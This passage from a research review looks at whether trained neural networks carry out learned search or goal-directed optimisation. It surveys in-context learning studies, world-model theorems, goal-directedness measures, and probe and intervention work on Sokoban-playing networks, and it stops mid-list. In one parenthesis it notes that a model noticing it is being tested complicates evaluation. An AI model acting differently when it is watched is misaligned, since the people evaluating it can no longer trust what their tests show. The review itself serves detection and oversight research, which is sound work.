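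Another participant asked whether learning something new counts as realistic, since it seems hard to do without search. The participant had watched a child play logic puzzles, at first by trying moves and backtracking. With experience, the child recognised solutions sooner, but she returned to trial and error when the puzzles got harder. If networks learn in a similar way, more training on a fixed set of puzzles would reduce search.

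### Training on more tasks

Related experiments have tested whether more training makes a network rely on its current input or on what it has memorised. In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Like search, it involves work at run time that training could have done in advance.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks on which they trained Transformers. Each training sequence had 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and a target. The target was a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise, and the network had to predict it using the earlier examples. The weights stayed the same within a sequence, and each set of weights counted as one task, so the researchers could control the exact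 number of tasks.

They compared the network's predictions with two strategies. The memorising strategy keeps the weights for every training task and averages them, giving more influence to the sets that better fit the examples so far. No other strategy achieves a lower loss on the training tasks. The general strategy is ridge regression, a standard method that fits new weights to the examples and pulls them towards zero to limit the effect of noise. It can handle tasks that were not in training.

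With up to about 64 tasks, the network's results matched the memorising strategy, and with more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then increased training without adding tasks, by using batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences instead of 256. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved the network away from ridge regression and towards memorising. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The change in direction came at the same number of tasks when the researchers doubled the training steps instead of using larger batches.

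The same increase in training pressure had opposite effects depending on the number of tasks. If we treat memorising as tuning and ridge regression as search, this looks more like the version of the 2019 model in which every bit of search requires the same amount of pressure than the version with f(x) = 10x². In the constant version, all additional pressure goes into tuning below a certain N and into search above it. The resemblance is loose because the experiment did not measure anything in bits, but it supports the idea that P can't be interpreted without N.

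Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks with many tasks simply hadn't trained for long enough to memorise them. They trained a smaller network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not change. Very long runs might still change it, but the learning curves above and below the threshold also had different shapes. Networks below it approached ridge regression early in training and then turned back towards memorising, while those above it kept approaching ridge regression.

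The experiments also bear on two of the other conditions, compression and capacity. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold, as the compression argument would suggest, but it also made the networks perform worse. Adding layers or widening them raised the threshold in the small network, while extra width made no difference in the larger one. The result for the small network fits the suspicion that bigger networks rely more on what they have stored, and is a reason to doubt that capacity mostly favours run-time computation.

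Ridge regression is a poor substitute for search, however. A network can calculate the weights directly with a formula:

weights = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not compare any candidate weights. The memorising strategy is arguably closer to search, because it scores a set of stored candidates, though it averages them instead of choosing one. If the networks literally carried out these calculations, a detector that treated the general strategy as search would have its labels the wrong way round. The researchers compared predictions, not internal steps, so their results don't show how the networks worked. (Some researchers think that such networks fit the weights by gradient descent as they run, which is a question for studies of their internals.)

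### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues found that more training can remove in-context learning after it has appeared (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023). They trained Transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or find a matching image in the input and copy its label.

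To distinguish between these strategies, the researchers tested the networks on inputs with the usual labels replaced by randomly assigned 0s and 1s. Memorised labels are useless on this test, so a network that does better than chance must be using the labelled images in the input. Test accuracy rose early in training and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs continued for 50 million steps.

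Any threshold on training pressure would misclassify networks in these runs. A detector calibrated on networks near the peak might treat 500,000 or more training steps as a sign of in-context learning. It would then give its strongest positive results to the networks trained for longest, which had largely lost that ability. Training loss would also be misleading, because it was lower after the ability had faded.

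The ability lasted longer with 12,800 characters than with 1,600, which again supports the idea that variety matters. Wider networks also kept it for longer, but deeper ones did not do so consistently. A moderate penalty on large parameters seemed to stop the ability from fading within the length of the runs, but too strong a penalty brought the fading back. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they suggest that the variety of natural language may help to explain why nobody had reported the fading in those models.

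In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller, two-layer Transformer to find out what replaces in-context learning. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the network remembered which label belonged to each character, but could use that memory only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong image. This strategy and in-context learning shared most of the second layer. As the network switched to the hybrid, the main change was in the first layer, where components that had attended to the previous item began to attend to the current one.

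This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. A new network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. They then tried second layers from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy, taken at different points in its training. Layers from between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier ones didn't, and later ones had become too specialised to help.

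The experiment shows how a strategy's reachability can change during training. Training could not easily find the strategy from a random start, but it could once another strategy had produced some of the parts. The strategy then became hard to find again. Total pressure does not capture these changes, because two runs can apply the same total pressure and pass through different intermediate stages.

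A small change in the data also changed the outcome. In the original set-up, the matching image in the input showed the same character as the unlabelled image, but in different handwriting. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, in-context learning persisted instead of fading, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one. They did not change the number of characters, the network or the length of training.

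In-context learning in these experiments only loosely resembles planning. The 2023 paper suggests that the network probably finds a match in the input and copies what follows it. This requires comparing the current image with earlier ones to find the closest match. But the input supplies the options, and the network neither generates alternatives nor predicts their consequences. The results are good evidence that stored strategies can replace run-time ones as training continues, but weaker evidence that they would replace learned search. Agents that plan in games such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, would provide a closer test.

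### World models

Planning also requires a way to predict the results of actions. The reader who defended heuristics accepted that working through possible moves in a game with known rules is search, but thought that a system usually lacks a good enough model of its surroundings to do this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, at least in a simplified setting, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned such a model.

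Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces fixed probabilities for the results of each action. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in a certain order, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability p that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most:

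√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that achieves long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities, even if it often fails. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, where a small absolute error can be large compared with the probability.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes and shuts again each time. The agent can bet that the door will open at most k times in 100 pushes, or that it will open more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these bets. A capable agent will choose "at most k" when k is 80 and "more than k" when k is 60. An observer who tries different values of k will see the choice switch at around 70, and can infer the probability without looking inside the agent.

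Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

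The theorem depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Training on such goals could apply any amount of pressure without guaranteeing a world model. The theorem also depends on what the agent can achieve, so a developer who knew only P would first have to show that this much pressure produces an agent that succeeds at long goals.

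Even then, having a world model does not show that an agent performs search. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. In the theorem, it means a set of estimated probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's behaviour. The agent need not store these probabilities in one place or consult them when it acts, and Richens and colleagues state that they have not proved that the agent uses them to plan.

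The method can't determine whether an agent searches, because its only input is the agent's policy. An observer would recover the same probabilities from a planner and from a table of the planner's choices. For most real tasks the table would be far too large to store, but a compact set of heuristics could produce the same choices.

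## Measuring optimisation from a trained system's behaviour

An observer can measure the optimisation a trained system exerts from its behaviour, without examining the training run. The bit measures do this by comparing outcomes with a default. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), instead measures how well a goal predicts the system's choices. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we can justifiably attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

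### How MEG works

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Choose a decision variable (which way the mouse goes), a target variable (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function (here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it).
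2. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this case, the policies go to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The "rationality parameter" β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, and infinite for one that never misses.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the mouse, and keep the one that predicts best. MEG is the average log probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, minus the average for a random guess.

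The best predictor also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which makes β equal to ln 2:

MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A perfect mouse is completely predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

In this example, MEG equals the KL divergence of the mouse's behaviour from random movement, but the two can differ. A mouse that always goes left is 1 bit away from random movement, but its MEG for cheese is 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time and knowing about the cheese doesn't help to predict its moves.

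Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change MEG. An older method puts the utilities directly into the formula with β fixed at 1. For a perfect mouse, it gives an average log probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. MEG avoids this because it fits β each time. Reversing the utilities doesn't change MEG either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. If this seems wrong, MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to the score for systems that do worse than chance.

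MEG is 0 for random choices and for any utility that the decision can't affect. Its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, which a system reaches by following a uniquely optimal policy. The maximum for ten decisions with four options each is 13.9 nats, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

### When the goal is unknown

Someone looking for a mesa-objective won't know the utility function in advance, so MEG can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. In the cheese example, there are effectively only three: preferring the cheese, avoiding it and being indifferent to it. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and gradient ascent adjusts its parameters to predict the system better. Gradient ascent may stop before finding the best function, so the result is a lower bound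 on the highest score.

The class of utility functions has to exclude those that depend directly on the system's actions. Otherwise, every deterministic system would get the maximum score, which is the arbitrary-target problem again. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal very little.

One theorem in the paper is useful for finding long-term goals. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, then MEG is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. An observer could therefore find evidence of a goal for next week by measuring how the system affects the world tomorrow.

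The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score fell overall because an easier goal provides less evidence of deliberate optimisation, since more policies do well at it. When the method had to find the utility function itself, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

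With one goal square, the unknown-utility score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. If the neural network could represent the true reward, the highest score among all the utility functions it can represent must be at least 37.8, so gradient ascent probably failed to find the maximum.

In a second experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, it scored only 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 with the utility unknown. One likely reason for the low score is that the method models a competent agent as less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose, whereas this agent was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. A planner that sometimes fails to carry out its chosen action could therefore score low.

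Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation for large problems. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer doesn't measure the variable the system is optimising. Two policies that differ only in their first move may go on to visit different parts of an environment, and their scores can then differ by any amount.

### Agents, devices and adaptation

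*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent by comparing two explanations of its behaviour. A "device" follows a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional errors. The two explanations start with equal probabilities, which are updated by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

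In their grid world, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. The agent explanation includes one goal per balloon. The device explanation includes every table that maps the previous move and the type of square ahead to the next move. There are four possible previous moves and six types of square, so each table has 24 entries. This gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic tables.

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight to the red balloon, and none of these steps suits another goal. The paper's formulas give this path a probability of 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 under the agent explanation and 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286 under the device explanation. The probability of an agent is then 286/(286 + 44), or 87%. But a device following the rule "keep going while the way is clear" would also take every one of these steps. The device explanation gives the path a lower probability only because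 it spreads its probability over more kinds of behaviour.

This method would be unreliable for detecting learned search, as one of the paper's examples shows. AlphaGo's policy network, used without tree search, reacts directly to the board. Orseau and colleagues say it still strongly invites an explanation in terms of goals, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A high probability of being an agent therefore means that a goal describes the system's behaviour compactly, which can be true even if the system compares no options.

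*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments instead of passive observation. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of attempts, while going left gets it in 30%. If the experimenters move the cheese mostly to the left and let the mouse learn this, a mouse that responds to consequences will start going left.

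The definition excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't adapt to a wider one. It also excludes a thermostat, which would keep following the same rule if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues likewise count reinforcement learning training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Evidence that retraining changes a policy is therefore evidence about the base optimiser. To look for a mesa-optimiser, the useful experiment is to keep the parameters fixed, tell the network that its actions now have different effects, and see whether it chooses differently.

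| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Chosen decisions and targets, access to the environment | A score from 0 to a maximum set by the number of options | Probably high for room temperature |
| *Agents and Devices* | A set of possible goals, a set of possible devices and prior probabilities for both | A probability that the system is an agent | Close to even |
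| *Discovering Agents* | Experiments that change how the world works, and a system that can learn of the change | A diagram that labels decisions and utilities | Not an agent, unless its designers are included |

Each method's answer depends on the analyst's choices. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only when the causal model includes the variables the paper uses to represent how the world works, and that one can draw the same model with or without them. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle, because one can usually interpret a system as an agent in many ways.

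*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internals. One problem it raises is how to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it. CliffWorld illustrates this, since the same policy served both "reach the goal region" and "reach its nearest squares". The objection is less damaging to a detector of learned search, because people who describe a network's goal differently may still agree on whether it generated and compared options, though behaviour alone may not tell them.

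### Goal-directedness in language models

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate these, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first test a model on parts of a task and use the results to predict how well it could do on the whole:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (predicted performance − random performance)

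Suppose picking blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, a model's measured abilities should allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. The models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely, divide three to five blocks into two towers as equal as possible, and build the towers despite distractions and random errors. A final task combined all of these.

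No model appeared to be fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the result was uncertain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

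The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly kept that order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But it covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was pursuing some other goal, such as finishing quickly. The score also does not measure search. With three blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, the tallest block on its own is always the best first tower, because the other two together are at least as tall. In a published transcript, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote out six arrangements of three blocks, calculated the difference in height for each, and chose the best. A model that knew the rule would have given the same answer without comparing arrangements.

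*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on finding routes through grids. The model could see the whole grid and reason in writing before each move. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, and on 15-by-15 grids, 78.7% were. The number of walls mattered more than grid size, as accuracy fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes without loops.

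When the model had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a heuristic was interfering with the goal in the prompt, but a planner that valued keys for their own sake might behave similarly.

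The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement could be chance, since two of the four moves are often optimal.

### The lookup-table argument

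A system that looks up maze solutions in a stored table can behave just like a planner in the mazes the table covers. If the planner is deterministic, a larger table could record what it does for every possible combination of goal and past observations. A system using that table would always do exactly what the planner does, without searching.

Any measure that depends only on how inputs lead to outputs has to give the planner and the table the same score. MEG uses the system's policy, the environment and the utility function, which are the same for both. *Agents and Devices* uses a sequence of inputs and outputs, and the language-model score uses performance on tasks and their parts. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* don't distinguish the two systems either, if the record includes the inputs from which the planner would learn of a change. The table might answer faster, but its designer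 could add a delay.

This result is stronger than the one for networks with equal training loss. Those networks might behave differently on new data, but the planner and its table behave identically on every input. A larger test set or a better formula therefore can't solve the problem without some information about how the system produces its answers.

### Are such tables too large?

The natural reply is that no real network could store such a table. To check this, take a family of square grids with n squares on each side. One square contains the agent and another contains the goal, and each of the rest is either open or a wall. The number of possible inputs is:

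n² × (n² − 1) × 2^(n² − 2)

Storing one of four moves takes 2 bits. Some of these grids have no route to the goal, so the figures slightly overstate what a table would need.

| Grid | Possible inputs | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9,216 | 2.3 kilobytes |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 million | 1 megabyte |
| 5 × 5 | 5 billion | 1.3 gigabytes |
| 6 × 6 | 22 trillion | 5.4 terabytes |
| 7 × 7 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 83 petabytes |
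| 15 × 15 | 6.8 × 10⁷¹ | 1.7 × 10⁷¹ bytes |

A network with 20 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 40 gigabytes. It could hold about 32 copies of the 5-by-5 table, but storing the 6-by-6 table would take about 135 such networks. The reply therefore fails for very small mazes but is decisive for larger ones, provided that the system can handle the whole family of mazes.

A test samples only a tiny part of that family. Arghal and colleagues generated 300 grids for their main behavioural tests. Even if every square were open, the agent could stand in at most 38,700 positions across all of them. Storing a move for each position would take less than 10 kilobytes, plus some way to recognise the grids. A system that had seen those grids in training could therefore pass by memorising moves, and ruling this out requires new grids.

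A more serious weakness in the reply is that a system doesn't need either a full table or a search. On a grid without walls, "step towards the goal" is optimal from every position and takes only a few bits to store. Mazes without loops have a compact solution too, known as dead-end filling:

1. Find every open square with at most one open neighbour, leaving out the agent's square and the goal.
2. Treat those squares as walls.
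3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The remaining squares form the only route to the goal. This procedure works in every connected maze without loops, whatever its size, but it never proposes or compares routes. Some people might call it search because it repeats a calculation, but it doesn't meet the criterion of generating options, evaluating them and choosing one.

The size of the table is therefore good evidence that a capable system has found some structure in its task, but it doesn't show whether the system uses that structure to search.

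### Behavioural tests that shift the odds

Behaviour can't prove that a system is searching, but it can be evidence for or against it. If 90% of searching systems would pass a test but only 30% of heuristic systems would, a pass triples the odds of search. If 80% of heuristic systems would pass, it raises the odds by only an eighth. So a good test is one that plausible heuristics fail. *Draft: Detecting optimization* suggests checking whether a suspected optimiser continues to maximise the same function in other environments.

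The simplest version of this test uses new instances. A system that has memorised its training mazes will fail, but one that follows a general rule can pass. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and found no significant change in performance. This is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised particular layouts, but a model following the rule "step towards the goal" would also pass, since the rule works equally well in any direction. Richens and colleagues note that agents without a built-in world model have generalised across a wide range of tasks, so success on new instances is not strong evidence of planning.

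A harder test uses grids where the agent must first move away from the goal. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in mazes than in open grids, as one would expect if it relied heavily on stepping towards the goal. But a planner with a poor map of the walls would also do worse in mazes, and the probes recovered walls less reliably than the positions of the agent and the goal.

Passing these tests also says little about very different situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on how it will behave in new environments. Even with that assumption, behavioural data have a theoretical limit as a guide to what the agent will do next. (A model that notices it is being tested creates a further problem.)

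Changing the goal tests whether the system selects actions for their consequences. Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed action from habit in people and animals, since a habit tends to continue after its result has lost its value. A maze agent that heads for a new exit as soon as the goal moves is not just repeating a stored route. But it could still be using a heuristic that takes the goal as an input, much as a thermostat responds to its dial. Changing what the actions do is a more demanding test. If the "left" command now moves the agent right, a planner whose model includes this change can work out a new sequence of commands. A heuristic system could also pass by learning one extra rule, which swaps left and right when the input signals the change. Failing the test doesn't prove that there is no search, because a planner could fail if its model of the controls is fixed.

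The most direct of these tests is to give the system more running time, which a search can use but a fixed rule can't. A maze with 20 junctions in a row and two choices at each has about a million routes. A program that checks 1,000 routes a second would need about 17 minutes to compare them all, and should usually find better routes the longer it runs. Some Sokoban agents solve more levels when they get extra computation steps before moving.

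Heuristics can also improve with time. In the block tasks, each measurement had an error of about 10%, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block was typically out by 0.8 cm, and the average of four by 0.4 cm. A system that took more measurements would therefore build better towers without considering more arrangements. A real search might show no benefit from extra time, either because it always stops at a fixed depth or because it has already found the best answer.

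Passing all three tests is better evidence than passing one, but the odds from each test can be multiplied in full only if heuristic systems pass or fail each test independently. Their results can be far from independent. Dead-end filling, for example, passes all three tests because it works on new mazes, adapts when the goal moves, and gets further with more time as each repetition removes more dead ends. To detect it, a tester would have to add loops to the mazes, so that several routes remain and the system has to find the shortest. A different heuristic, such as choosing the branch that initially heads towards the goal, might then pass on many of the new mazes, and the tester would have to design another set to rule it out.

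## Checking for search inside the network

A tester who relies on behaviour has to rule out heuristics one at a time. With a copy of the network, the tester can instead examine how it arrives at its answers, by recording its activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) or changing them partway through a run. The clearest results come from networks that play Sokoban and chess, games where researchers know what a plan would look like.

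### Four signs of search

Learned search generates options, evaluates them and uses the result to choose. If a network does this, a researcher should be able to find:

- options, meaning activations that stand for at least two possible courses of action
- an evaluation, meaning activations that reflect how well each option would turn out
- a choice that depends on the evaluation, so that the option with the better score wins
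- predictable changes in behaviour when someone alters the options, their scores or the way the network chooses between them

If a maze agent uses search to choose between two routes at a fork, some of its activations should represent the left route and others the right. The network should also represent which route is shorter. If that is the left one, and a researcher lowers its score and changes nothing else, the agent should go right. An agent that represents only the route it is about to take has a plan, but there is no evidence that it compared that plan with an alternative.

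Researchers define planning and search differently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent could meet this standard with one plan at a time, abandoning it when it runs into a wall. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as forming several complete or partial plans and selecting the one with the highest value. Both papers study the same type of network, and their different definitions explain much of their apparent disagreement.

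### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a maze agent's activations encode its next turn, they record its activations and next turn in thousands of positions, then fit the probe's weights to predict the turn from the activations. If the probe also predicts the turn in new positions, the activations encode it.

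A probe may be able to predict an agent's future moves from its network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. For example, a wall-following agent's position in a fixed maze determines its next ten moves, so a probe that can read the position can learn to predict all ten, even though the agent never looks beyond the nearest wall. Researchers can partly control for this by training the same probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random parameters. If those probes do much worse, the trained network has probably done some of the computation needed to predict the moves. The control still doesn't show that the result of that computation affects what the agent does.

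Researchers can test this directly with an intervention, in which they change some activations during a run and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. They can set activations to zero (ablation), copy them from a run on a different input (patching) or add a chosen vector to them (steering). They also need a control here, usually a random change of similar size, because any large enough disturbance will change a network's output.

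A linear probe also suggests what to change. If h is the list of activations and p is the list of the probe's weights, the probe's score is h·p, which is the sum of each activation times its weight. The smallest change that raises this score to a chosen level α is:

h′ = h + p × (α − h·p) / (p·p)

For example, h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4) give a score of 7. To raise the score to 32, the multiplier must be (32 − 7)/25 = 1, so the new activations are (4, 5). If the score stands for "this box will move up", and the box then moves up instead of right, the network uses what the probe measures.

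### Time to think in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. It can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board. The researchers did not build in a planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules.

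After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves. When the DRC was trained with four boxes and tested with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour. They asked whether a good definition should exclude a network that, like the lookup table, imitates a planner almost perfectly. In one test, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium-difficulty levels, DRC networks then solved about 5% more, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing. We would expect this gain from search, but a heuristic that improves with repetition could also produce it.

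Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy in 2024 and looked at where the gain came from. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Waiting seems to have helped by stopping the agent from making a greedy move that ruined the rest of the level.

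The agent also gave itself more time to think by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. The game has no "wait" action, and each step slightly reduces the agent's reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent think for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. This suggests that the circles weren't accidental.

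These runs also provide evidence on whether run-time computation fades as training continues, as in-context learning did in some Transformers. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. This decline with further training need not mean that the network planned less. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it had learned when to stop and think without being made to.

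### The plan inside the network

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would next enter each square, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. Each probe was given only the 32 activations that one layer stored for the square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board.

The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predicted routes became steadily more accurate. In some levels, a route first ran into an obstacle and then changed. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, but they support this interpretation with examples rather than measurements.

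To test whether the agent used the routes, they designed levels with a short way and a long way to reach the same result. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is high enough that the raw success rate for walking would be misleading without this control.

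The levels in this test were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on hard levels from a standard collection and got much more mixed results. They scored their probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a probe misses cases or gives false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the agent's action as intended |
|---|---|---|
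| Direction each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but changing the information it decoded hardly affected the agent. Only changing the box directions had a strong effect, so judging by F1 scores alone would have overstated how much of this information the network used to plan. For box directions, the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it could send the box in any alternative direction that did not immediately trap it.

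So the network had a plan and used it. But in 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it did not search. They found no sign that the network held two plans at once, and a probe for the value of a plan failed. The benefit of thinking time also didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level.

### Competing routes

A year later, part of the same team reached a different conclusion by studying the network's parameters as well as its activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which stores one number per square, and found that 59 hold pieces of routes. For instance, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

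Erasing what these 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to there being more of them. Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing through probes had. The researchers think the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

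They then traced how the network builds a route:

1. Weights connected to the input start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these pieces across the board, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
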